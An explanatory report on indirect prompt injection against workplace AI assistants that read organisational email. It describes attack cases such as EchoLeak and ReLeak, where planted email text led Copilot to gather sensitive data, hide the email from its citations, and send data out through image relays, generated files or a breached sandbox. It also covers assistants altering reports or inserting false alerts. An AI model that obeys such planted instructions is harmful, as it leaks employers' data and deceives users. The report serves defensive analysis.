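# Defending AI assistants with organisational data against indirect prompt injection

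## How text in an email can direct an AI assistant

Indirect prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. The attacker places text in something the model will later read, such as an email, a shared document or a web page, and the model treats that text as an instruction. Microsoft calls this a cross-prompt injection attack, or XPIA. It became a problem for employers once they let language models read their email.

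A workplace AI assistant is a language model that is connected to an organisation's mail, files or tools and works with the permissions of the employee using it. Microsoft 365 Copilot is available in Word, Outlook and Teams. According to Microsoft, it bases its answers on the employee's emails, files, chats and meetings, the web, and anything the employee attaches. Google's Gemini can summarise Gmail threads, draft replies, find information in older mail and stored files, and create calendar events, according to Google's *Collaborate with Gemini in Gmail (Workspace Labs)*. In this report, the maker is the company that builds and runs the assistant, and the deploying organisation is the employer that turns it on and decides what it can access.

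### From a request to an answer

Suppose an employee asks the assistant what a supplier wrote about a late delivery. The model does not contain the company's mail, so the assistant has to search for the answer first. According to Microsoft's description of Copilot's architecture, Copilot searches the employee's mail, chats and documents, adds what it finds to the request, sends the combined text to the model, and returns the model's response. Microsoft calls the search-and-add step "grounding", but the more general term is "retrieval".

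The model's context is all the text it receives at once. It consists of the maker's standing instructions on how the assistant should behave, the employee's request, and retrieved content. Anyone may have written the retrieved content.

Permissions do not stop outsiders from adding text to the material Copilot searches. Copilot searches only what the signed-in employee may open, which keeps a junior clerk from reading the board's papers through it. But that material includes the employee's mailbox, which is designed to accept messages from outside, even from people who cannot read any of the company's files.

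### Why the model can take reading matter for orders

Developers train language models to follow instructions in ordinary language, which is why the models are useful. Indirect prompt injection exploits the same ability, as Microsoft acknowledges in its account of its defences against the attack.

Developers try to mark which text has the authority to instruct the model. The model receives its context as one continuous stream, with tags that label each stretch as coming from the developer, the user or an outside source. The model should use text from outside sources as information, but never follow instructions in it. However, the tags are also just text in the stream, and the model takes them into account only because it has learned to.

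Older software had a comparable weakness, SQL injection, and largely overcame it. An attacker types database commands into a web form, and the database runs them. The fix is to send the command and the user's data separately, so that the database can never run the data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models have no equivalent fix, because a model only predicts the next token (piece of text) and has no internal distinction between data and instructions. Training a model to rank instructions and marking text as data are attempts to add that distinction to a technology that lacks it.

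*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) gives this some experimental support. Ye and colleagues built probes, small classifiers that read from a model's internal activity whose text the model takes a passage to be. They trained the probes on identical passages wrapped in different tags, so that the probes could learn only the effect of the tag. When they then relabelled users' words in real conversations as outside content, the probes still registered those words as the user's at 76 to 88 per cent across four models. The models identified the speaker by how the text sounded rather than by its label. The effect carried over to behaviour. In 1,000 attempts to make an AI agent send out a private file, the attack worked 2 per cent of the time where the planted command registered least as the user's own words, and 70 per cent where it registered most. The four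 models had between 20 and 120 billion parameters, and Ye and colleagues left larger ones to later work.

David C's "no distinction" describes the usual design of these models, but other designs are possible. An ordinary model turns a word into the same numbers whether it appears in an instruction or a document. *ASIDE* (2025) proposes an architecture that rotates the numbers for document text, so that they differ from those for instructions from the first step. Models built this way scored better at separating instructions from data, even without special safety training, but they are still far from giving the guarantee that a database gives.

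### Direct and indirect injection

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022 and at first described what is now called direct injection, in which users attack the system they are typing into, for instance to get round its content rules. In indirect injection, the user is the victim and the attacker is a third party who never uses the assistant directly. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) makes the same distinction and lists emails, documents and calendar invitations as carriers of indirect injections.

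*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic account of indirect prompt injection. The researchers built mock assistants on OpenAI's models, with tools to search the web, read and send email and look up an address book. They also tested Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot at the time. Planted instructions steered both the mock assistants and Bing Chat. Bing Chat blocked certain prompts when a user typed them but followed them when they appeared in a web page, often for the rest of the conversation. The attacker often had to state only a goal, and the model worked out how to persuade the user. Workplace assistants are exposed to both kinds of delivery the paper describes: passive, where a search retrieves the planted text, and active, where the attacker emails it to the target.

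These demonstrations used models from early 2023, many of them with mock tools and prepared content, so they do not show how often an attack would succeed against a current product. Models have since become less likely to obey a bare command in a web page. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), attackers have adapted, and the most effective attacks now resemble social engineering, in which a plausible business message gives the assistant a reason to do what the attacker wants. Outside researchers reported one such email to OpenAI in 2025. In testing, it worked half the time when a user asked ChatGPT to research the day's mail. The result covers only one email and one request, though the request was an ordinary one.

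### Two harms

A planted instruction can make the assistant act against the organisation. One of the most widely reported forms of this is exfiltration, the movement of private data out to the attacker. The assistant finds something the employee has access to and sends it out, for example in a web address that leads to the attacker's server or through a tool that writes to a public place. The assistant may also act in the employee's name. Microsoft gives the example of an assistant that sends phishing links to colleagues. The messages pass the usual checks for forged senders because they come from the employee's account. David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", a program that someone without its privileges can manipulate into using them. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, observes that the harm can come from a combination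 of actions that are each authorised.

Some of these attacks are zero-click, meaning that the victim does not have to act on the malicious message or even open it. The employee may still trigger the attack by asking the assistant an ordinary question that brings the message up, though Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, allows that an injection may work without any user input. The first known zero-click case against an AI agent was EchoLeak, a flaw in Copilot reported in June 2025 (Fortune, 2025). Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, described three more Copilot flaws in December 2026. Microsoft has patched all three, according to Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*.

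The other harm occurs when the assistant gives an employee a false or alarming answer and the employee believes it. This requires no leak and no action beyond answering. The security firm Permiso got Copilot to add a false security alert to its summary of an email. Permiso's *CO-PILOT, DISENGAGE AUTOPHISH* argues that people who have learned to distrust emails have not been trained to distrust the assistant's summary panel. Microsoft treated this as a security flaw and published a CVE (a public identifier for a known vulnerability) for it in March 2026. *Microsoft Copilot’s ‘Word worm’ still works 144 days after disclosure* (Constantin, 2026) reports that text planted in a Word file made Copilot alter a report without drawing attention to the change.

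Much of the public record concerns Copilot, but both harms can also affect other assistants. Permiso cites an earlier demonstration in which Gemini's email summaries showed a false warning, and the email that worked half the time targeted ChatGPT.

### Two kinds of defence

Microsoft divides its defences into probabilistic and deterministic ones. A probabilistic defence makes an attack less likely to work without ruling it out. Examples include training a model to disregard planted instructions and using a classifier, a model trained to label text as malicious or harmless. A deterministic defence is a fixed rule that blocks a given outcome whatever the model does. For example, after the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported a flaw that let data leak through the address of an image, Microsoft blocked that route, so an injection could no longer use it even if it fooled the model.

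Microsoft prefers deterministic defences where they are possible, but each one guarantees only that a specific outcome is prevented. Blocking images, for example, does not stop a false sentence from appearing in a summary. No one yet has a fixed rule that recognises planted instructions, which Microsoft describes as an open research problem. Gavish counts user confirmation among Google's deterministic defences. It is deterministic in that the assistant cannot proceed without a click, but it does not ensure that the user has a good reason to click.

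### An invoice email, from filter to payment

In a hypothetical example, a company pays a regular supplier every month. An attacker sends its accounts clerk what looks like a routine email about an invoice, with new bank details for the supplier. This kind of fraud predates AI assistants, and the clerk would be no worse off if the assistant only reported that an email from an unfamiliar address asks for a change of account. But the email also contains an instruction intended to make the assistant present the new account as the supplier's established details.

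The message first reaches a mail filter run by the mail provider or a security firm. Filters have long looked for malicious links and attachments, but this email needs neither. In July 2026, Microsoft (2026) told administrators that, for customers on certain plans, its filter, Defender for Office 365, would also look for planted instructions and quarantine the detections with the highest confidence. Touil (2026) reports that the filter caught almost 10,000 attempts in four weeks. A well-written invoice note is still hard to detect. OpenAI says that, for a classifier placed in front of an assistant, detecting such a message amounts to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

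If the filter lets the email through, it stays in the mailbox. The clerk may find it odd and report it, as Google asks Gmail users to do with deceptive messages, or may never notice it. The deploying organisation decides whether the assistant can search the mailbox.

Some days later, the clerk asks the assistant which supplier payments are due and to which accounts. The assistant retrieves the genuine emails and also the attacker's, because the attacker's is recent and concerns the right supplier. The assistant's maker can build in a defence at this stage. Gemini, for example, sometimes excludes a malicious message from the material it uses to answer, or declines to answer. The clerk could also have narrowed the search by telling the assistant to use only the company's supplier register.

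Once the email is in the model's context, only the developer's safeguards can keep the planted instruction from affecting the answer, and these are probabilistic, so an injection may still succeed. Training may lead the model to ignore the instruction. Microsoft also uses a technique it calls Spotlighting, which marks outside text so that the model can better recognise it, and offers a classifier, Prompt Shields, to catch injections before they affect the output.

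If the defences fail, the clerk gets a tidy list of payments with one wrong account number in it. The assistant's maker decides how clearly the answer shows where each detail came from. Copilot provides citations, and Microsoft advises employees to review the sources and confirm critical details before acting. The clerk will see the strange address in the original email only by following the citation.

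The payment is the last step, and neither the assistant's maker nor the mail provider is involved in it. The clerk can phone the supplier on a number already on file. The organisation can also set its payment system to refuse any new account until a second person approves it. This rule applies whatever the assistant wrote, but it gives little protection if the second person consults the same assistant and gets the same answer.

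If the attacker had used the email to seek the company's supplier contracts instead of a payment, the approval rule would not have helped. The outcome would have depended on whether the assistant could access the contracts and send them outside the company.

### Who should carry the defence

Makers of AI assistants and the National Cyber Security Centre agree that some planted instructions will get through. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (quoted in Fortune, 2025), and Gavish writes much the same about Google Workspace. There are four main competing views on who should deal with the instructions that get through.

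- The assistant's maker should carry the defence, because nobody else can change the model or the software around it.
- Mail providers and security firms should carry it, because they can remove a malicious message before any assistant reads it.
- The deploying organisation should carry it, because it decides what the assistant can reach and do, and so how much a successful attack can cost.
- Employees should carry it, because they see the answer last and can check it before they act on it.

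## The case for making the assistant's maker responsible

The argument for making the maker responsible is that it controls the software. Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT run on their makers' servers, so customers cannot patch them. The maker writes the code that puts retrieved email into the model's context and the code that handles the model's answer, so it controls whether that answer can contain a link or load an image. An employer can restrict what the assistant searches, but cannot change how the assistant processes what it finds. Employees can do little to prevent a zero-click attack, because it works without them opening the attacker's message or doing anything unusual.

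A repair by the maker also protects every customer at once. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that more than 10,000 businesses had built Copilot into their work by mid-2024. Few of them could have found the flaw the paper describes, and none could have repaired it.

### EchoLeak

In January 2025 Aim Labs, a research team at Aim Security, built EchoLeak, a working attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, and reported it privately to Microsoft. The flaw it exploited is listed as CVE-2025-32711, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Reddy and Gujral, of George Washington University, later drew on Aim Labs' published account for their case study, so the study explains the finding but does not independently confirm it.

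The attacker in EchoLeak had no account at the victim's company and could not query Copilot. They could only send an employee an email, which contained no malware. The attack took effect only when the employee asked Copilot a question and Copilot retrieved the email along with other material. An instruction in the email directed Copilot to pick out the most sensitive details in its context, so the possible loss depended on which employee received the email and what they asked.

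Three protections should have stopped the leak. Microsoft's classifier for planted instructions missed the ones in this attack because they read like a normal business request to a human reader. Copilot also removed outside links from its answers, but it did not recognise every way of writing a link. Finally, the browser would load images only from approved addresses, but one of these belonged to a Microsoft service that fetched outside pages on request, and the attack used it as a relay. If the approved list had blocked the image, the attacker would still have had a working link, but the employee would have had to click it.

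Only the classifier was a probabilistic defence. The link rule and the approved list were fixed rules, the kind Microsoft prefers. Both worked as written, but they failed because their programmers had not covered every case. Such errors are common in software, and only Microsoft could correct these.

The employee had almost no chance of noticing. The email also contained an instruction for Copilot to leave the email out of its answer, so an employee who followed Microsoft's advice to check the sources would not have found it among them. According to Reddy and Gujral, the employee would at most have seen what looked like a broken link or image.

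Microsoft began repairs by April 2025, finished them on its own servers in May and published an advisory on 11 June, the day Aim Labs made its research public. Customers had nothing to install. Microsoft reported no evidence that anyone had used the flaw in a real attack. Keeping the flaw secret was sensible, since an early warning would also have told attackers where to look. But for about four months, customers' safety depended on how quickly Microsoft fixed the flaw and on nobody else finding it.

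Most of the remedies that Reddy and Gujral propose are also changes to the maker's software. They would separate outside email from internal documents in the context, label each passage with its origin, filter incoming text before the model reads it and tighten the approved list. Microsoft's repairs reportedly added options to keep outside messages out of some of Copilot's work. Customers can choose such a setting only after Microsoft has built it. The drawback is that an assistant that ignores outside mail cannot tell a clerk what a supplier wrote.

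### ReLeak

Cato Networks, a network security company, bought Aim Security in September 2025. On 3 December 2026 the same researchers, now called Cato AI Labs, published three more zero-click attacks on Copilot under the name ReLeak. All three began as EchoLeak had, with an unread email that Copilot retrieved while answering an ordinary question, but they differed in how they sent the data out. The table is based on the accounts of Faisal and of Antipov (2026), in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*, a Russian news report.

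| How the data left | Identifier | Date of repair (2026) | Severity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| An image in Copilot's answer, relayed by Bing | CVE-2026-124115 | 15 November | Unconfirmed |
| A Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file that Copilot created | CVE-2026-124132 | 11 November | Unconfirmed |
| Program code that Copilot ran | CVE-2026-78501 | 17 September | 8.6, raised from 7.4 |

Microsoft rated the code flaw "Critical". The identifiers are less certain than EchoLeak's. Faisal notes that two of the three were still marked "reserved" when Cato published, meaning their full public records had not yet appeared.

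The file flaw is strong evidence for the maker's responsibility. Copilot saved a document with a link containing confidential data, and Microsoft's servers later processed the document in the background. Antipov reports that in Cato's tests the data left between one and eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if the employee never opened the file. Because the request came from Microsoft's servers, not the employee's computer, a firewall on the company's own network could not have blocked it.

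The code flaw shows a weakness in deterministic defences. Copilot can write and run small programs in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate them from other systems. Microsoft promised in its documentation that these sandboxes had no network traffic in or out, but the researchers broke the isolation and sent data directly to an outside server. A customer who had read the documentation carefully would have believed that data could not leave this way. Agents that customers build with two other Microsoft products, Agent Builder and Copilot Studio, can use the same code tool, but nobody has confirmed that the flaw affected them.

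Cato reported the three flaws between 29 July and 20 August, so Microsoft took between four and just over seven weeks to repair the code flaw and roughly twelve to sixteen weeks to repair the other two. EchoLeak had taken about four months. Four flaws are too few to show a trend, but the slower ReLeak repairs suggest that closing a route can still take about three months, even when the maker controls every server involved.

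Cato's researchers wrote that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak and that Microsoft's protections against injection had failed to block any of the three attacks. Cato sells AI security products and has an interest in that verdict. Copilot did refuse some attempts, and the team used AI agents, under human direction, to write test cases, study those refusals and adjust the next attempt. But Cato published no count of the refusals, so its results don't measure how many attempts Microsoft's protections stopped. ReLeak does show that a persistent team could still get confidential data out by more than one route, more than a year after the EchoLeak fix.

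Cato said it knew of no affected customers. That is weaker evidence than Microsoft's statement about EchoLeak, because an outside researcher cannot search Microsoft's logs for signs of an attack.

### Two flaws that needed the user's help

Microsoft also dealt with two widely reported Copilot flaws in the summer of 2026 that were not zero-click. SearchLeak, which some web pages confuse with EchoLeak, needed the victim to click one link, which led to a genuine microsoft.com address. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes how researchers at the security firm Varonis used the flaw to take emails, meeting details and one-time login codes. Filters that look for suspicious addresses were unlikely to flag the link, according to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*. Employees trained to check where a link leads would also have seen an address they trusted.

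CoSnitch followed in August. Cybersecurity Advisors Network's *Week 35* (2026) uses that name for a flaw that combined exfiltration with "memory poisoning", the planting of false material in what an assistant remembers between conversations. The Microsoft Security Response Center's notice, *CVE-2026-24301 Microsoft Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*, lists the affected product as "Copilot Web", not Microsoft 365 Copilot, and records that the attack required some action by the user. CoSnitch is therefore weaker evidence about assistants that read company mail.

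The severity ratings for these flaws are hard to compare. Microsoft rates each flaw with a word from its own scale and a number from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), an industry scale that runs to 10. It rated SearchLeak "critical" but scored it 6.5, while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5 (The Hacker News, *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails*, 2026). Microsoft also rated CoSnitch "critical" but scored it 8.8, so an employer who reads only the word would rank the two flaws equally.

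### What Microsoft undertakes to do

Microsoft groups its defences by the stage at which they act. It uses Spotlighting and standing instructions that discourage the model from obeying outside text to prevent injections. It uses Prompt Shields to detect them, which can also alert a company's security staff. The remaining measures limit the impact of an injection that gets through. They include access controls, blocking known routes for sending data out, and requiring the user to approve certain actions.

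Microsoft compares the last group to protections that software makers have long used against memory errors. Programmers cannot find every such error, so they add safeguards that make the remaining ones hard to exploit. Microsoft likewise writes that its approach "does not rely on our ability to block all prompt injections". It aims to design its systems so that an injection can succeed without any security impact on customers.

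Microsoft set this demanding standard for itself. By that standard, the classifier's failure in EchoLeak was expected, and the serious failure was that the data could still leave afterwards. The same is true of ReLeak. A critic can hold Microsoft responsible for these leaks without claiming that it should have recognised every planted instruction.

The scheme also gives some of the work to customers and their employees. A customer can apply sensitivity labels, which mark files as confidential, and use Purview, Microsoft's data governance product, to stop Copilot from summarising files with certain labels. These controls protect only labelled files. When Copilot drafts an email in Outlook, the employee must approve the text and send it. Microsoft accepts that such approvals make the product less convenient. They also apply only to actions that the software presents for approval. EchoLeak involved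 no such step, because browsers load images without the user's approval.

### When an injection counts as a flaw

A maker that takes responsibility for flaws has to decide what counts as a flaw. Microsoft treats an injection as a vulnerability only when it has a security impact, such as exfiltration or an action the user did not intend. It reasons that software puts text into a model's context so that the text can influence the answer. If a colleague emails to say that a meeting has moved to Thursday, the assistant's answer about the meeting should change. A rule against all influence from outside text would classify every useful summary as a security flaw.

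The rule is harder to apply when the harm is a false answer, which involves neither a leak nor an unintended action. Microsoft published a CVE for the false security alert that Permiso placed in an email summary, so in practice its definition can extend to deception. But Constantin reports that the planted text that made Copilot alter a Word report still worked 144 days after disclosure. That is longer than Microsoft took to repair any of the ReLeak flaws.

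The rule also affects what Microsoft repairs. Suppose Copilot obeys a planted instruction to collect salary data but has no means of sending the data anywhere. Nothing has leaked, so under Microsoft's definition there may be no vulnerability to fix. If a later update gives Copilot a new way to contact outside servers, the same behaviour can leak the data. Cato's account of ReLeak fits this pattern. As Faisal summarises it, Copilot gained the ability to render images, write files and run code, and each ability created another route for data to leave, while Copilot still failed to separate content from instructions.

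Microsoft publishes CVEs even for flaws in hosted services that it has already fixed and that customers can do nothing about. Its stated purpose in the CoSnitch notice is "further transparency". Microsoft Security Response Center's *CVE-2026-26164 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* also covers a flaw that required no customer action, though that flaw may not be a case of prompt injection. These notices let outsiders check a maker's record, but a simple count of CVEs is a poor way to compare makers because a company that published none would look best.

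Like Microsoft, Google and OpenAI do not promise to stop every injection. OpenAI's doubts about filters also support Microsoft's aim of limiting the impact, because a maker may gain more by restricting what an assistant can do after an injection succeeds than by improving a filter that cannot check the facts. EchoLeak and ReLeak are both Copilot cases, so their repair times cannot show whether Microsoft is faster or slower than Google, OpenAI or Anthropic.

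### How far "inherent risk" excuses the maker

Microsoft calls indirect prompt injection an "inherent risk" of language models. This claim would suit a maker even if it were false, but David C of the National Cyber Security Centre, who has no product to defend, reaches much the same conclusion, and the experiments by Ye and colleagues lend it some support. It would therefore be unreasonable to demand a guarantee that no model will ever obey a planted instruction.

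However, the difficulty of making a model distinguish instructions from data excuses less than it may seem to. In EchoLeak and ReLeak, getting the model to follow injected instructions was only one part of the attack. The data then passed through a link filter, an image relay, a file-processing service or a sandbox. None of these is a language model, and Microsoft could repair each of them without first solving that problem.

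A company that knows a risk is inherent is still responsible for taking it on. Microsoft decided to let the same assistant read mail from strangers, search confidential files and load images from the internet. Each ability is useful, and the danger comes mainly from combining them. Customers can turn some of them off where Microsoft provides a setting, but Microsoft decides which settings exist and what the defaults are.

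The maker's reply is much stronger when the harm is a false answer. In the invoice example, no data has to leave the company, so closing every outward route would not prevent the harm. The maker could show more clearly that the account number came from an unfamiliar sender, but it still would not know which account the supplier really uses. The company has that information in its records.

The customer also partly determines what an attack can reach. EchoLeak and ReLeak could take only what the employee using the assistant was allowed to see. Two companies with the same unpatched assistant could therefore suffer very different losses if one let all its staff open the payroll files and the other did not. Holding the maker responsible for the flaw does not make it responsible for that difference in losses.

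### Closing one route at a time

Microsoft says that when someone reports a flaw, it fixes that case and looks for variants. After blocking the image route that Johann Rehberger reported, it took similar steps against certain untrusted links. The later history of image flaws suggests how hard this is. By January 2025 Copilot had an approved list of image addresses, which EchoLeak bypassed through a Microsoft service. In June 2026 Varonis published SearchLeak, which used Bing to send data out. Within about ten weeks Cato had reported the ReLeak image flaw, which also used Bing but, unlike SearchLeak, needed no click. Antipov describes the two channels as similar. They may not have had the same fault, but Microsoft's search for variants had evidently left a usable route through Bing.

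One difficulty is that an approved list allows or blocks a request based on its address. A company of Microsoft's size runs many services that fetch outside pages, for example to show a preview or a search result. An attacker can use any of them as a relay if it will pass on a request the attacker has shaped. To close this route fully, the maker has to examine what each approved service does with the requests it receives, and check again when a service changes.

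New features add to the work. Microsoft (2026) keeps a running list of additions to Copilot, and the entry dated 4 November 2026 covers a single week. Most additions probably create no way out for data, so the length of the list does not measure the danger. The risk comes from features that fetch, write, run or send something, especially when they interact with older services. A tool that writes a Word document looks harmless when tested alone, but in ReLeak the data leaked later, when a different part of Microsoft's system processed the document.

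AI may speed up the search for both attackers and makers. Cato's agents helped a small team find three separate routes, and a criminal group could use agents in the same way. A maker could too, and unlike the criminals it can also see its own code and logs and test a feature before release. Microsoft does some of this searching itself. Its notice on CoSnitch credits one of its employees alongside two outside researchers.

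Closing routes one at a time has worked so far in the limited sense that researchers found EchoLeak and the ReLeak flaws before any known attacker did, and Microsoft closed them. But this method depends on defenders finding each new route before attackers do, and it leaves customers exposed until the route is closed. Microsoft knew by 20 August 2026 of a way to take data out through Copilot but did not close it until 15 November, and Cato did not describe it publicly until 3 December. A more lasting repair would be to redesign the assistant so that outside text cannot influence where data can go.

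## The case for filtering messages before the assistant reads them

Only an assistant's maker can redesign it, so customers have to wait for the maker to do so. Mail providers and security firms propose filtering messages earlier, at the gateway, where a company's mail system accepts or refuses messages from outside. If the gateway holds a message back, the employee cannot open it and the assistant cannot retrieve it. According to Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections*, Microsoft's search system indexes the text of delivered mail, including text the reader cannot see, and Copilot draws on that index. Messages stopped at the gateway are not added to that index.

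One filter also protects every assistant that reads the mailbox. A company may use Copilot, connect ChatGPT to the same mail and later buy a third product. Each maker defends only its own assistant, but a message the filter stops reaches none of them. Ryan Kalember of the email security firm Proofpoint, quoted in eSecurity Planet's *Proofpoint's New Agentic AI Security Solutions Address Key Challenges*, argues that "every email is a prompt", whether or not the company intends it to be. In September 2025 Proofpoint announced a product to block instructions planted in email, and named Copilot and Gemini as targets of such instructions.

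Filters can also use evidence that a language model usually lacks, such as the sender's history and whether the same message has gone to thousands of other companies. This helps when an injection accompanies ordinary fraud. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a phishing email, found by the security firm Barracuda, that contained a password-protected attachment for the employee and a hidden instruction that could make an assistant present the message as legitimate or urgent. A filter that blocks such an email because of its attachment also blocks the instruction, even without recognising it. But this email came from a public-sector domain and had a trusted spam score, which helped it get past filters that rely on reputation.

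### How Defender handles a suspected injection

Microsoft Defender for Office 365 is a paid mail filter that already looked for spam, phishing and malware before Microsoft added prompt injection protection in 2026. O365Reports' *Detect and Block AI Prompt Injection Attacks in Emails with Microsoft Defender* (2026) sets out what happens to an incoming message:

1. Defender analyses the subject, the body, any text hidden from the reader and any earlier messages quoted in the thread. It converts encoded passages to a standard form first. A language model helps to classify the content, and Defender combines the result with its other signals about the email.
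2. If Defender detects an injection, it gives the message the verdict "High Confidence Phishing", which it also uses for ordinary phishing.
3. It adds the label "Prompt Injection Protection", so that security staff can tell these messages from other phishing.
4. It quarantines the message instead of delivering it. By default, it deletes quarantined messages permanently after 15 days.
5. Administrators can search for the label, see who sent the messages and which employees they were addressed to, and then release, delete or report each one.

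Classification is probabilistic, but a fixed rule quarantines every message the classifier flags. The wording of a quarantined message cannot influence an assistant unless an administrator releases the message.

Microsoft planned a public preview for early July 2026 and general release for early September, according to *MC1422060* (2026), a notice to administrators. A revision dated 2 September moved general release to early October. Touil reported in late November that Defender was quarantining these messages.

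The protection is on by default for eligible customers, so administrators don't have to turn it on. The main restriction is that customers need Defender for Office 365 Plan 2, which Microsoft includes in its Office 365 E5, Microsoft 365 E5 and Microsoft 365 E7 subscriptions. Copilot can read any shared mailbox that the employee has access to, so Office 365 IT Pros conclude that shared mailboxes that receive outside mail should have Plan 2 licences as well. In the invoice example, the attacker's email could well arrive in a shared accounts mailbox.

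### Gmail and Google Workspace

Google's published defences instead check for planted instructions after Gmail has filtered incoming mail, when an employee asks Gemini to use particular messages or files. Google says Gmail automatically blocks more than 99.9 per cent of spam, phishing and malware, but that figure is for harmful mail in general.

Google tells administrators that Gemini analyses this material for threats and excludes anything suspect from its answer. The employee then sees a notice that Gemini excluded some content for security reasons or, if all the material was suspect, that Google identified and blocked a security risk.

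This check covers documents as well as email, whereas a gateway filter covers only email. A mistake also matters less, because a harmless message that Gemini wrongly excludes is still in the mailbox for the employee to read. But the check protects only Gemini. If the company connects another maker's assistant to the same Gmail account, that assistant can retrieve a message that Gemini excluded and has to rely on its own defences. The employee can also still open the message and be deceived by it.

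### Removing hidden text and checking answers

Attackers often hide a planted instruction from the employee, for example in characters that a screen does not display. Software can remove such text before any model reads the message. Microsoft (2026) recommends doing this both before mail filters examine an email and before an AI assistant reads it. Removal is a deterministic defence for the characters it covers, because a model cannot follow text it never receives, and nobody has to judge what the text was for. Steve Wilson, quoted by ReversingLabs, a software security firm, argues that detecting text hidden from a reader is much easier than detecting prompt injection in general.

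However, hidden text is poor evidence of an attack on an assistant. Microsoft's first rule for finding one group of invisible characters kept catching harmless emails that contained the flag emojis of England, Scotland or Wales, which are built from the same characters. After Microsoft excluded the flags, most of the remaining hits were harmless too, and some came from security researchers forwarding or testing messages. In February 2026, the daily total jumped from about 21,000 to more than 1.3 million because the senders of a phishing campaign used the characters to break up words that filters look for. The messages Microsoft sampled contained no instructions for an AI assistant.

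Mimecast's *Prompt injection vs. scanner evasion* makes the same distinction. Mimecast, which sells email security, points out that hidden text is common in the footers, templates and accessibility features of legitimate mail. Its product therefore looks for hidden text first, then compares it with known attacks and the sender's usual behaviour.

A second check of that kind makes sense when the filter must decide whether to hold a message. Removing hidden text only from the assistant's copy is less risky, because the employee keeps the original. A Welsh flag emoji may turn into a plain black flag in that copy, which hardly matters. Removing accessibility text could matter more, for instance if the prices shown in an image appear as text only in its description.

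Some proposals check the assistant's answer instead of the incoming message. Marco Figueroa, who manages Mozilla's bug bounty programmes for generative AI, reported the Gemini flaw that let an attacker put a false warning and a fake support number into an email summary. According to Paubox, Figueroa recommended scanning summaries for urgent messages, links and phone numbers. Google already does part of this. Gemini replaces suspicious links with a removal notice, and it does not load images from outside addresses, so Google believes the image route used in EchoLeak does not apply to Gemini.

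A mail filter cannot check an answer that the assistant has not yet written. The security firms' advice to check answers therefore depends on the assistant's maker, who has to build the check or let another product inspect the output. Scanning also works best when the false answer looks unusual. A security alert containing a phone number stands out, but one wrong account number in a list of them does not. Barracuda recommends human approval for payments and changes to supplier details, and the deploying organisation has to arrange that approval.

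### What an outside firm can add

Third-party email security products connect to a company's mail in two main ways. A secure email gateway inspects messages before delivery. An integrated cloud email security product connects to the mail service through its API and typically removes malicious messages after delivery. This delay matters more once an assistant reads the mailbox. If a product removes a message ten minutes after it arrives, the assistant may already have used it in an answer.

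An outside firm can cover customers who use Gmail or do not have Plan 2. It may also inspect mail that never passes through a gateway. BriefGlance's *Proofpoint Targets AI Agent Risks with Unified Security Platform* reports that Proofpoint is combining its gateway with a product that monitors email between colleagues. That could help if an attacker used one employee's hijacked account to send planted instructions to others. Mimecast says it also inspects attachments and images for hidden content.

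The benefit of such products is disputed, mostly by companies that sell them. Microsoft (2026) compared Defender with rival products on real mail from February to April 2026. It reported that Defender missed 59 per cent fewer high-severity threats than the closest rival gateway. It also found that integrated products added to Defender improved the detection of malicious mail by an average of 0.13 per cent, and the filtering of promotional and bulk mail by 16.85 per cent. If those figures are right, most customers who add an integrated product to Defender get less promotional and bulk mail in their inboxes but little extra security.

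Microsoft designed the comparison and sells the product that won it. Check Point's *Prevention Before the Inbox* objects that, for integrated products, Microsoft counted a catch only when the product moved a message that had already been delivered. Check Point's product is built to stop messages before delivery, so the comparison did not count its main function. Check Point prefers the research firm Gartner's December 2025 ratings, which placed it first of 14 vendors for core email protection with a score of 3.49, while Defender tied for eighth with 3.15. The objection to Microsoft's method is reasonable, but Check Point also chose a ranking that it had won. Trend Micro welcomed Microsoft's openness while promoting its own product as better than built-in filters.

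Gartner does not sell a mail filter, so its ratings are the closest of these to an independent comparison. But they cover email security in general and use data from October 2025, nine months before Defender's prompt injection protection entered preview. Microsoft's figures for February to April also predate that protection. *Latest Microsoft Defender email security benchmarking insights* (Lefferts, 2026) continued Microsoft's series in September, and is again a seller's account of its own product. No published independent test seems to compare these filters on planted instructions. A company considering a second filter would have to run a trial on its own mail and ask each seller whether its product acts before or after delivery.

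### What a mail filter misses

A gateway filter inspects only what passes through the gateway. Collab365's *Defender blocks hostile email prompts before Copilot sees them* warns that Defender's new protection covers inbound email and does not make every file, Teams message or web page safe for Copilot to use. An entry added directly to a shared calendar would also bypass this protection. The text that made Copilot alter a Word report was in a file, which an email-only filter would not have examined once it was in a shared folder.

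Microsoft handles some of these cases inside the assistant. Nakibly (2025), in *How Microsoft Defender helps security teams detect prompt injection attacks*, explains that Defender can alert security staff when Copilot detects a planted instruction in a file on SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing service. This defence shares a brand name with the mail filter but works differently, because Copilot detects the instruction when an employee uses the assistant, after the file has been stored.

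A check made on arrival also misses messages delivered before the check existed. Office 365 IT Pros contrasts this check with a separate rule that stops Copilot from using external email, including messages already in the mailbox, and that does not require Plan 2.

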